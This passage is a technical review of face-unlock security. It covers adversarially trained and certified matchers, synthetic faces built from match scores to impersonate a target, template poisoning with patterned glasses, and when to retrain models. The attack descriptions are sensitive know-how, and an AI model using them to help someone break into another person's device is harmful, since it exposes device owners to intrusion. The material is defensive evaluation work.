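Hardened matchers reject more genuine users when the threshold is stricter. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, tested four hardened matchers from the RobFR library at a FAR of 1 in 1,000 and found that they accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. Three ordinary matchers in the same paper accepted 99.7% on the same collection of faces, at even lower FARs. The ordinary matchers' much larger training sets explain part of that gap, but the hardened matchers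 are still far from usable. Even with the best of them, an owner would have to type the passcode after roughly half of all attempts, and Android requires a FAR 50 times lower than the one tested.

To admit only 1 stranger in 1,000, one of the TRADES matchers needed a cosine similarity threshold of 0.918, a squared distance of 0.16, so its embeddings of different people must lie very close together. This may explain the lost accuracy, since a matcher can resist small changes by responding less to all differences between images, including those between faces.

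### Two tests with clean and attacked results

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that alters people's photos so that online services cannot recognise them. To test whether a service could defend itself, the researchers trained one network normally and another on an equal mix of ordinary and altered pictures. They used 23,435 pictures of 50 people, which is a very small training set for a face matcher. The networks were also trained to name the person shown, not to decide whether two faces match.

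The 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) held a competition closer to face unlock, described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). Teams submitted matchers without knowing which attacks the organisers would use in the final test. The organisers built the gradient-based attacks on an open ArcFace model and relied on them to work against the submitted matchers too. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are the same. Random guessing would give 50%.

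| Test | Matcher | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Off | Ordinary | Correct names (higher is better) | 60.13% | 41.49% |
| Face-Off | Adversarial training | Correct names (higher is better) | 48.22% | 48.59% |
| IJCB 2025 | FaceNet with blurred pictures (winner) | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 4.11% | 25.93% |
| IJCB 2025 | Noise removal before matching | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 12.90% | 34.35% |
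| IJCB 2025 | Adversarial training | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 39.24% | 49.62% |

In the Face-Off test, the attack no longer made any difference to the hardened network, but the network had become worse at its job. It lost 11.9 points on ordinary pictures and gained 7.1 on altered ones. If every mistake mattered equally, hardening would pay only when attackers had altered more than about 63% of the pictures:

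11.91 / (11.91 + 7.10) = 0.63

For a face lock, one break-in can do far more harm than one wrongful refusal. Training a face matcher to resist attack lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but by only 1.9 on another collection of pictures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no sign that commercial services had accepted any such loss. Pictures they had altered in August 2018 still fooled services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ two years later.

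The competition's adversarially trained entry was barely better than guessing under attack. It was already very poor on ordinary pictures, so the result is better evidence about that entry than about adversarial training in general. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how a team trains the matcher and on whether the attacks used in training resemble the later ones.

The winning entry blurred each picture slightly before matching it, which smooths out faint pixel changes. It was most vulnerable to two evasion attacks. Drawing a black grid over the face succeeded 71% of the time, and corrupting the brightness values succeeded 82% of the time. Impersonation matters more for unlocking, and the two impersonation methods succeeded against the winner in 6.1% and 19.8% of attempts, compared with about 47% for the hardened entry. But nobody designed the attacks with the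 blur in mind, and an attacker who knew about it could search for an altered picture that still works after blurring.

A second part of the competition tested detectors, which reject a suspicious picture instead of trying to match it correctly. The best detector overall missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of ordinary pictures. If a matcher already refuses 2% of the owner's attempts and the errors are independent, adding this detector would raise that to 5.4%. A variant of the same detector missed slightly fewer attacks, 0.16%, but flagged 17% of ordinary pictures. Detectors also did poorly on the black grid, which none of the training attacks resembled.

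### Certified matchers

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a matcher will resist later attacks, because the nine-round search finds a strong attack but not always the strongest, and a later attacker may find a better one. A certified matcher has a mathematical proof that no change to the image smaller than a stated size can alter its decision. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik and colleagues, 2024) presents such a matcher for faces, according to Kim and colleagues.

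One way to obtain a proof is to build the network so that its embedding never moves further than the picture does. Suppose that a stranger's embedding is at an ordinary distance D from the template and that the matcher accepts distances below t. An attacker has to move the embedding by at least D − t, so the picture has to change by at least as much:

safe change = D − t

If the squared distance is 1.6 and the threshold δ is 1.1, D is 1.26 and t is 1.05. The safe change is about 0.22, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If that change is spread evenly over the 37,632 numbers in a small colour picture, each number changes by about 0.3 brightness levels.

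The proof holds against every attacker, including those with the matcher's weights, but only for changes up to that size. Glasses that change 5% of the numbers by 100 levels produce a total change of 17, nearly 80 times the safe change in this example. Two strangers whose faces already fall within the matching threshold get no protection, because the proof guarantees only that the matcher's decision stays the same, even when it is wrong.

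### Synthetic faces that match a chosen person

Both kinds of defence are designed for an attacker who starts from a picture and changes it a little. Kim and colleagues instead generate a new face, which can look like someone of a different sex or race from the target and still match.

Their method relies on a property of embeddings. If the attacker takes many photos of men, computes their embeddings and finds the 100 directions in which these vary most, nearly any mixture of those directions corresponds to a man's face. The attacker then keeps only the part of the target's embedding that lies along those directions, and a second network draws a face to fit it. For an embedding with d numbers and a set of k directions, the average squared similarity between the original and the remaining part is k/d. With 100 directions and 512 numbers, the similarity is about

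√(100 / 512) = 0.44

That corresponds to a squared distance of 1.12. The three ordinary matchers reach their best accuracy at thresholds between about 1.5 and 1.65, so they would accept the new face. A stricter threshold makes the attack harder. The attacker would need 128 directions to reach a similarity of 0.5.

Against an online service, the attacker compares the target's photo with 100 prepared faces and uses the returned scores to work out the mixture. In a test with 500 celebrities, 92% to 99% of the resulting faces passed Amazon's face comparison at its default setting, and 9% to 41% passed at the strict setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Kim and colleagues also put generated faces on dating profiles, and their own real faces then passed the apps' live checks against those pictures.

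The next table shows how the defended matchers performed, all at a FAR of 1 in 1,000. The altered-picture attack in the third column could make changes much larger than the usual limits.

| Matcher | Genuine pairs accepted | Altered-picture attack succeeded | Synthetic-face attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
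| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Certified matcher | 84.0% | 25.5% | 76% to 91% |

This attack does not invalidate the certified matcher's proof, which covers only small changes to an existing image, not newly generated faces.

The zeros for the hardened matchers overstate how well they resist attack. These matchers reject about half or more of the genuine pairs, so they would reject many impostors too. Kim and colleagues suspect that the matchers' unusual scores also weakened the attack, which relies on the target matcher behaving much like the attacker's own. The attack worked better against the hardened matchers when the team generated the faces without using the scores.

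To attack a phone, someone would have to show the generated face to the camera as a photo or on a screen, and the liveness check could catch it. Phones also do not reveal match scores. Operators that compare selfies with uploaded photos are more exposed. They can withhold the scores or add noise to them, though noise may make matching less accurate.

Kim and colleagues also trained a matcher differently, pulling pictures of the same person closer together so that it could use a stricter threshold. The share of synthetic faces that matched their targets fell from 97% or more to between 3% and 16%. They present this matcher as a prototype, and warn that tightening an existing matcher's threshold without retraining it would cause too many refusals.

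### Combining an accurate matcher with a robust one

A system with two matchers might avoid some of the accuracy loss. Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 models at 8 levels per number, and the one with the highest clean accuracy combines a robust model with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tried a similar idea on faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*.

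Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a system that identifies people in a database of photos from the web. Some people alter their photos with tools such as Fawkes and LowKey before posting them, so that the system will fail to recognise them later. When one person had altered all their photos, an ordinary matcher misidentified that person 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. The researchers retrained the matcher on pictures that the tools had altered, and the extra errors disappeared. This was easier than defending a phone, because the attacker, in this case the person altering the photos, had to commit to an alteration before the defender trained the matcher.

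They then ran the most accurate matcher first, which identified 96.6% of people correctly by itself. If its best match was not close enough, they used a robust matcher instead. They set the cut-off so that fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed the robust matcher. The combination was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as the first matcher alone, and it kept most of the robust matcher's resistance to attack.

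One robust matcher started as CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. It was 83% accurate on ordinary faces and made errors on 29% of pictures under the LowKey attack. Training it on faces raised its accuracy on ordinary faces above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the attack. Averaging the two versions' weights, with 60% from the face-trained version, gave 92% accuracy on ordinary faces and a 16% error rate under attack. The averaged model was more resistant than either version, but a few points less accurate on ordinary faces than the face-trained one.

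The two-matcher arrangement does not carry over directly to face unlock. Fawkes and LowKey alter a face so that it matches no one closely, so the first matcher returns a low-confidence result and the second one runs. Someone trying to open another person's phone wants a close match with the owner. If the attack works, the first matcher returns a high-confidence match and the phone never runs the robust one. Running the robust matcher only after a refusal would also give strangers a second chance to unlock the phone.

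A phone would need the opposite rule, under which both matchers have to accept the face. The first could then keep out ordinary strangers, so the second could use a fairly loose threshold. Suppose the first refuses the owner 2% of the time and the second is RobFR's 91.3% matcher, with its errors evenly divided. If refusals are independent, the total is

1 − 0.98 × 0.913 = 10.5%

An owner who unlocks the phone 100 times a day would get eight or nine extra refusals. That is far fewer than with the hardened matcher alone at a strict threshold, but the overall refusal rate would exceed Android's 10% limit. The manufacturer would also have to test whether an attacker could fool both matchers with one picture.

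### Unequal protection

An average success rate can hide differences between groups of people. Kim and colleagues generated faces in five groups and, for each group, chose targets from outside it. An ordinary matcher with the same design as their stricter prototype accepted nearly all the faces in every group, while the prototype reduced the risk more for some groups than for others.

| Group of the generated faces | Matched the target, ordinary matcher | Matched the target, stricter prototype |
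|---|---|---|
| White | 100% | 15.5% |
| Male | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Black | 99.7% | 4.6% |
| Female | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Asian | 99.3% | 2.5% |

White faces passed the prototype about six times as often as Asian ones. The targets for the White faces were people whom a classifier had not labelled White, so the defence protected those people less well than it did on average. The difference was smaller for the certified matcher, where White faces succeeded 91% of the time and Black and Asian faces 76% to 79%.

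Some of these gaps may come from the attack itself, because Kim and colleagues used about 2.1 million pictures to work out the directions of White faces but fewer than 160,000 for each of the other two racial groups. With equal data, the gaps might shrink. A manufacturer that tested only the average would still miss them, and a defence that adds refusals may also add more for some groups than for others. Reporting FRR and attack success separately for each group would show both problems.

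## Updating the stored face template

A template records how the owner looked at enrolment. As their appearance changes, new captures match the template less closely, and the phone rejects the owner more often. A template update adds newer captures so that the owner doesn't have to enrol again, but each addition risks including someone else's face.

### Why a template goes stale

Many causes of failed recognition are temporary. Microsoft advises extra enrolments for people who sometimes wear certain glasses or use the computer in sunlight, which contains a lot of near-infrared light. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* also lists make-up, hats that cast shadows and strong light from one side as causes. It tells owners to scan their face again if they change their facial hair.

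Ageing changes a face slowly and permanently. A NIST presentation on the Secure Technology Alliance website quotes a testing standard that defines template ageing as the increase in error rates caused by changes over time in the face, in how the person presents it, and in the sensor. NIST takes this to mean mostly irreversible changes, so a beard, which can be shaved off, would not count.

To measure how ageing affects face recognition, researchers compare an early photo of each person with later ones. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million photos taken up to 18 years later. The algorithms missed more matches as the gap between photos grew, but the most accurate ones made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate ones made after four.

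Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, turned each face into a code of 64 bits and counted the bits that differed between two photos of the same person. They fitted a separate line for each of 566 people:

differing bits = a + b × years between the photos

Fitting each person separately keeps differences between people from looking like ageing. The typical slope was between 1 and 1.4 bits per decade (the paper's text and table disagree), or about 2% of the code. Over the four years somebody might keep a phone, that is about half a bit. For most adults, a new beard or pair of glasses probably causes more refusals than ageing.

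Children's faces change much faster. Grother reported that, ten years after enrolment, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers. It was searching a border database of 1.6 million people, which is harder than comparing a face with a phone's one owner. Toddlers are harder still to recognise. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) reports a best true acceptance rate of 47.55% at the first follow-up session, at a FAR of 1 in 1,000, so a lock with that matcher would refuse a small child more than half the time.

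### Face ID's two update routes

Face ID can update its template after a successful match or a near miss. When a face matches and the capture is good enough, Face ID may keep the new embedding and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. This requires no action from the owner, who is not notified.

The near-miss route works as follows:

1. Face ID refuses a face, but the match is better than a second, looser threshold.
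2. Somebody enters the correct passcode immediately afterwards.
3. The phone takes another capture and adds its embedding to the template.
4. It discards that embedding after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the person stops matching against it.

Apple does not give the looser threshold or the number of matches. The faces from the earlier three-number example can illustrate this route. Suppose that δ is 0.7, the looser threshold is 1.1, and the phone accepts any face close enough to at least one stored embedding. The last column shows the distances after the phone has learned the owner's scarf.

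| New capture | Squared distance at first | Result at first | If the passcode follows | Distance once the scarf is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, good light | 0.08 | accept | not needed | 0.08 |
| Owner, scarf and poor light | 1.04 | refuse | added | 0 |
| Stranger who resembles the owner | 0.72 | refuse | added | 0.08 |
| Stranger who does not | 1.28 | refuse | not added | 0.72 |

The update lets the owner unlock the phone while wearing a scarf, but it also lets in the lookalike, who never entered the passcode, because the lookalike's embedding happens to be close to that of the owner in a scarf. Such a coincidence is much less likely with real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers, but each stored embedding is still one more that a stranger could match. Discarding old additions limits that risk, but an owner who wears a scarf only in winter may then have to repeat the update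 every year.

### Updates with and without a PIN

Researchers call an update supervised if the person must first prove their identity another way, and unsupervised if the system relies on the face alone. The traditional unsupervised method, according to *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020), adds any capture whose distance from the template is below an update threshold. Some versions then select which captures to keep, so that near-duplicates do not fill the template.

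*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gave Windows Hello as an example of supervised updating, because it asked for the PIN or password before changing the template. Microsoft's current instructions describe only a manual update, in which the owner opens the settings, chooses "Improve recognition" and scans their face again. This adds a template to the existing one. But according to How-To Geek's instructions for Windows 10, the owner can confirm this step with either a PIN or their face. A face check adds little protection, because anyone the matcher already accepts by mistake would pass it.

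| Update | What it requires | Cost to the owner | Who else could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID after a match | An accepted face | None | Somebody the phone has already accepted by mistake |
| Face ID after a near miss | The passcode, straight after the refusal | Typing it once | A lookalike who knows the passcode |
| Windows Hello's "Improve recognition" | A sign-in and a new scan | Noticing the problem and opening the settings | Anyone who can sign in |

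Supervision works best for rare, large changes, such as shaving off a beard. If a phone asked for the passcode before every small update, the owner would lose much of the convenience of face unlock.

### Template poisoning

In a template poisoning attack, an attacker gives the system a series of face captures that each pass as the owner but look slightly more like the attacker than the last. The system adds them to the stored template, and the range of faces it accepts shifts towards the attacker's. Eventually the attacker can unlock the device without a disguise.

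A straight line is enough to show the steps. Suppose that the owner's ten enrolled captures all lie at 0, the attacker's face lies at 10, and the system accepts anything within 6 of the average stored capture. The attacker puts each false capture right at the edge of the accepted region. After k of them, the edge lies at

6 + 6 × [1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/(10 + k)]

| False captures added | Average of the template | Edge of the accepted region |
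|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 6.55 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 7.51 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 8.34 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 10.01 |

After the tenth capture, the system accepts the attacker. The owner, at 0, is still within 6 of the average and notices nothing. If the system instead compared new faces with the nearest stored capture, a single false capture at 6 would be enough for the attacker to get in, because the attacker is 4 away from it.

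Biggio and colleagues described this kind of attack on face templates in 2012, and in 2013 extended it to attackers who know less about the system. Their 2013 attack worked against an older type of face recognition and shifted the template away from the owner's face. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the system refused the owner more than 40% of the time after five false captures and more than 90% after ten. A victim would soon enrol again, which would end the attack.

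Lovisotto and colleagues designed a stealthier version of the attack for neural networks. Their attacker has one photo of the victim, can hold the device but not tamper with its software, and wears coloured glasses with a new pattern for each step. The first accepted capture unlocks the device, and later ones update the template until the attacker no longer needs the glasses.

The researchers used photos of 500 people from VGGFace2, a public collection. They set the thresholds on 100 people and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from the other 400. Each victim enrolled ten photos, and the system added every face it accepted. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted more than half of the attacker's own photos without glasses. The table gives the range across three networks when the attacker knew the network.

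| How the system compares a face with the template | After 1 false capture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capture | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent captures count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest capture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest, recent captures count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine, recent captures count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

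Every version exceeded 70% after ten captures. Giving recent captures more weight helps a template follow a changing face, but it also made the first few false captures more effective. The false rejection rate hardly changed during the attack, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect one.

When the attackers had to design the glasses on a network other than the target's, about 15% of attacks succeeded, and the rate ranged from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks and the comparison rule. Most attacks failed because the system never accepted the disguise. Even this test favored the attacker, because the rule for choosing how far to move at each step came from trials on the target system with other people's faces, and a phone would not allow a stranger that many tries.

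These results probably overstate the danger to a current phone. The glasses were only edited into digital photos, and similar glasses have failed against newer matchers in front of a real camera. The thresholds gave error rates of 0.9% to 3%, while Android requires a FAR of 1 in 50,000. On the straight line, tightening the limit from 6 to 4 raises the number of false captures needed from 10 to 37. It also means the average has to move so far that the system starts refusing the owner before it accepts the attacker. The test system also kept false captures permanently, whereas Face ID discards learned data after a limited number of matches.

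### Detecting a template that keeps moving one way

Earlier researchers had proposed two defences. Biggio and colleagues (2015) drew a boundary around the template and reversed any series of updates that quickly moved its centre outside. Kloft and Laskov (2010) suggested monitoring whether the system starts refusing the genuine user more often. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a new beard can also move the template across such a boundary, and that their own attack barely increases refusals.

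They look instead at the direction of each update. If c is the centre of the owner's template and xᵢ is the embedding of a new capture, the direction is dᵢ = c − xᵢ. The system compares two consecutive directions by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (dᵢ · dᵢ₊₁) / (‖dᵢ‖ × ‖dᵢ₊₁‖)

The result is 1 if both updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With the centre at (0, 0), false captures at (3, 1) and (4, 1) give 0.997, while ordinary ones at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0. The attacker has to keep moving towards one particular face, so a run of high values is suspicious.

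Some legitimate updates also move the template in a consistent direction. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million legitimate updates. The table gives the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss attacks and flag legitimate updates at the same rate.

| Reason for the legitimate updates | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
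| Age (photos within three years) | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Angle of the face | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The paper summarises these rates as 7% to 14%. The detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second false capture, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photos. It then removed the false captures from the template.

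The detector also rejects some of the owner's legitimate updates. At a 7.7% error rate, and if errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of ten legitimate updates 55% of the time. For an owner who has just started wearing glasses, the error rate is 14.3%, and the chance rises to 79%. Losing one update does little harm, but a phone that kept rejecting captures with the new glasses would keep refusing the owner's face. Asking for the passcode when an update looks suspicious would let most of the legitimate ones through.

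The test also used an attack that was easy to detect. The attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the false captures came one after another, whereas on a phone in daily use the owner's own captures would often come between them.

### What a stricter update rule costs

A simpler defence is to make the update threshold stricter than the match threshold. Suppose the system on the straight line still accepts faces within 6 of the average but stores only those within 3. The attacker then needs 30 false captures instead of 10.

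Suppose the owner grows a beard, which moves their face to 5 and then to 7. If the system stores everything it accepts, ten unlocks at 5 move the average to 2.5, and the full beard at 7 is only 4.5 away. Under the stricter rule, the system accepts the short beard but never stores it, so the average stays at 0 and the system refuses the owner once the beard has grown.

Lovisotto and colleagues write that current systems generally use the same threshold for matching and updating, so that templates keep up with real changes in the user's appearance. Face ID also learns from faces it has just rejected if they were close to matching and the person then enters the passcode, which it relies on as evidence that the person is the owner.

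### When a relative knows the passcode

Relying on the passcode to identify the owner fails in families that share one. In 2017, two brothers posted a video in which both unlocked the same iPhone X. iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* explained that they had trained the phone. According to Ubergizmo (2017), the second brother had entered the passcode each time Face ID refused him, and the phone had treated his face as a change in the owner's appearance.

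A phone can also learn another person's face by accident. 9to5Mac covered a ten-year-old who could unlock his mother's iPhone, and suggested that repeated tests for a video might have trained it to accept him. The boy's age is another possible explanation, given Apple's warning about young children. The phone takes its second capture after the passcode is entered, so if a parent types the passcode while a child holds the phone, it may add the child's face to the stored template.

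A learned face gives no extra access to somebody who knows the current passcode, but it could still unlock the phone after the passcode changes. In an informal test by 7labs, a family member's face stopped working after the owner changed the passcode, while the owner's still worked. That is only one trial, and Apple does not list a passcode change among the events that delete learned data. For an owner who wants to withdraw a relative's access, it is safer to reset Face ID as well as change the passcode.

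### When to reset and enrol again

Resetting Face ID deletes what the phone has learned since enrolment. On Windows, removing the stored face and scanning again leaves only the latest scan, so Microsoft recommends "Improve recognition" to users who just have trouble signing in.

| Problem | What a reset and new enrolment do |
|---|---|
| The phone has learned a relative's face | Remove it, but the phone can learn it again if the relative still knows the passcode |
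| Somebody has poisoned the template | Remove the false captures, though the attacker can start again |
| A twin or similar-looking sibling can unlock the phone | Nothing lasting, because the resemblance remains |
| A photo of the owner unlocks the phone | Nothing, because the liveness check is unchanged |
| The owner has new glasses or a new beard | Store the new look, but discard captures of the old one |
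| A child has grown | Restore accuracy until the child's face changes again |

A reset can also show why a phone accepts a relative's face. In *Face ID recognizing sister's face on my iPhone* (2025), an owner reported on Apple's forum that the phone had begun to accept their sister, and another user asked whether she knew the passcode. If the phone accepted her immediately after a passcode change and a new enrolment, the cause would be resemblance, but if it rejected her, the cause would more likely be learned data. A reset doesn't change the matcher, so it can't fix a weakness in the network.

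Adults whose phone still recognises them have little reason to re-enrol on a schedule. Ganmati and colleagues suggest re-enrolling every five to ten years for smart cards, and many people replace their phone sooner. Scheduled re-enrolment is more useful to an operator that compares customers with a photo taken years ago, because its template may never update automatically. Grother and colleagues conclude that only scheduled recapture can mitigate the effects of ageing, as when a country reissues passports. Before accepting a new photo, the operator should check the customer's identity by some means other than the old template. Otherwise, a person who already passes as the customer could replace the template with their own face.

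## When to retrain the model, and what an update can break

A matcher that mistakes too many people for one another, or a liveness model that misses a new kind of mask, needs retraining, which changes its weights. Users cannot fix either problem by enrolling again. On a phone, only the manufacturer can retrain the model. An operator that runs its own face comparison can retrain its models or press its supplier to do so.

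### Reasons to retrain

Error rates can drift even if nobody touches the model. Jiang (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, attributes the weak performance of liveness models in new settings to pictures that differ from those used in training and to new kinds of attack. A new camera can suddenly cause the first problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, add changes in lighting and in who uses the system. A model may work well on average but poorly for one group of people, which is a reason to retrain it with more pictures of that group.

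New spoofs do not have to be sophisticated. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) tested 28 nylon masks, printed with people's faces and bought from an Etsy seller, on both human wearers and mannequins. A liveness model trained on paper, screens and rigid masks may have had no similar examples in its training data.

A new adversarial attack can also force a change. In April 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows Hello that let an attacker at the computer pass as its owner. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) attributes the flaw to inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations". Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked (heise online's *Windows*). After the update, Windows Hello required a colour camera to see a visible face, according to Microsoft's release notes (2025). Face unlock therefore stopped working in dark rooms, where the infrared camera alone had previously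 been enough (Windows Central's *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark*). A manufacturer can probably ship a rule like this sooner than a retrained model, but here owners lost one of the feature's main conveniences.

### A schedule, an alarm or a cost rule

The simplest policy is to retrain on fixed dates. Another is to monitor the error rate and retrain when it crosses a limit or when a statistical test detects a change. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main test, a simple classifier sorted 10,000 examples into two classes, and the correct rule changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the change for a model that stayed frozen between retrainings, as a phone's matcher does between releases.

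| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Limit on the error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical change detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best when the rule changed once. The error limit often reacted to random noise, and when retraining was quick, it used up its whole allowance before the real change came. The change detector used only 30% of its allowance during gradual change, because errors never jumped sharply enough to trigger it. The alarms' small advantage in the last column could be due to chance.

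The schedule also has to leave enough time to retrain and release each model. When this took 520 steps and the schedule called for a new model every 500, the system skipped every other retraining.

These results come from a much simpler model than a face matcher. Dasari also assumed that the system receives the right answer immediately after each decision, which is the best case for the alarms. The alarms would probably do even worse in face authentication, where the right answer may arrive months later or never.

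Neither a schedule nor an alarm takes account of what retraining costs. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a simple rule that does:

retrain if P(shift) > cost of replacing the model / cost of keeping an outdated one

P(shift) is the probability that conditions have really changed. The cost of replacement includes computing, testing and the risk of new faults.

A hypothetical bank uses face checks to approve payments and retrains its liveness model every six months. Two months after the last retraining, a website starts selling a mask that the model fails to detect. If criminals are using the mask, the bank loses $30,000 a month until it retrains. An extra retraining costs $36,000 and, for simplicity, takes no time. Fraud reports take two months to reach the bank.

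| Policy | Cost if criminals use the mask | Cost if they do not | Average cost if the chance is 10% | Average cost if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait four months for the scheduled retraining | $120,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Retrain when fraud reports arrive | $96,000 | $0 | $9,600 | $48,000 |
| Retrain now | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

Under the cost rule, retraining now is better than waiting for the schedule if the chance that criminals are using the mask exceeds 36,000 / 120,000, or 30%. If the bank can rely on fraud reports, retraining now is the cheapest choice only if that chance exceeds 36,000 / 96,000, or 37.5%. If the reports never arrive, waiting for them costs as much as waiting for the schedule.

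Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend this reasoning to a series of decisions. They add up the cost of every retraining and every error over a period, and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can pay:

best number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of decision dates. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of using a model for one period if all its predictions were wrong. L is the largest possible difference in error rate between models trained in consecutive periods. If the right-hand side is below 1, retraining even once costs more than it saves.

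Suppose the bank makes a million face checks a month, each error costs $1, and a model trained a month later makes at most 100 fewer errors a month. Then α is 0.036 and L is 0.0001. Over 12 months the limit is 12 − 19 = −7, so slow ageing alone would not justify retraining the model even once. The bank's six-monthly schedule makes sense only as a defence against larger changes, such as new spoofs.

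Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts how old and new models will perform and allows for uncertainty in the forecasts. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, none of which contained faces. On electricity price data, a standard change detector triggered one retraining on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The forecasting method averaged 2.5 retrainings when they were cheap and 0.1 when they were expensive. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best choice would have been to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap and never when it was expensive.

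### Why an operator may not see the problem

Unlike retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining triggered by an alarm or a cost rule depends on evidence that the model is failing, and a successful attack leaves very little. The log records the attack as an ordinary unlock. If a service accepts a million faces a day and 20 are spoofs, the spoofs raise the number of acceptances by 0.002%, far less than ordinary daily variation. The victim may report the fraud weeks later or blame a stolen password.

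Wrongful refusals are easier to count than wrongful acceptances, because a correct passcode entered right after a refusal suggests that the face was the owner's. But phones compare faces on the device, and an app that uses the phone's face unlock receives little more than whether it succeeded. A bank therefore cannot tell whether one customer's phone has become too strict and another's too lenient.

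Alarms also work badly when the event of interest is rare. Dasari tried to include a set of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial settings, the change detector used up its allowance on false alarms. Nearly half of the measured features changed over time, but the model did not consistently become less accurate. Likewise, a change in the pictures reaching a face matcher is a reason to test the matcher, but does not prove that it needs retraining.

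Deliberate tests give more dependable evidence. An operator can buy newly released masks and measure SAR every few months, without waiting for a user to be attacked. For ordinary errors, *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) describes a way to estimate a service's accuracy without labelling every picture by hand. The method's automatic labels agreed with human ones for about 99.5% of celebrity pictures and 97.8% of athlete pictures, although it slightly underestimated error rates.

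### Better on average, worse on some faces

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on pictures that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call each such failure a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

NF = pictures the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all test pictures

For a phone owner, a negative flip means face unlock refuses them in conditions where it worked before the update. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a similar measure for attacks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. A robustness negative flip is a picture for which an attack failed against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They search for the most effective alteration against each model separately, because reusing the picture altered to attack the old model could miss a new weakness.

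Angioni and colleagues attacked seven hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench using 2,000 test pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. They then compared every pair of models as if one were replacing the other. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of all test pictures became vulnerable.

In the worst of the updates studied in detail, the attack's success rate fell slightly, from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 7.2% of pictures became resistant and 6.3% became vulnerable. The old model had resisted the attack on 58.45% of pictures, and the update made about one in nine of those vulnerable.

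Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the newer model and trains it further. For each altered picture x′ showing an object of class y, it minimises

(1 − a − b) × L(f(x′), y) + a × D(f, newer model) + b × D(f, old model)

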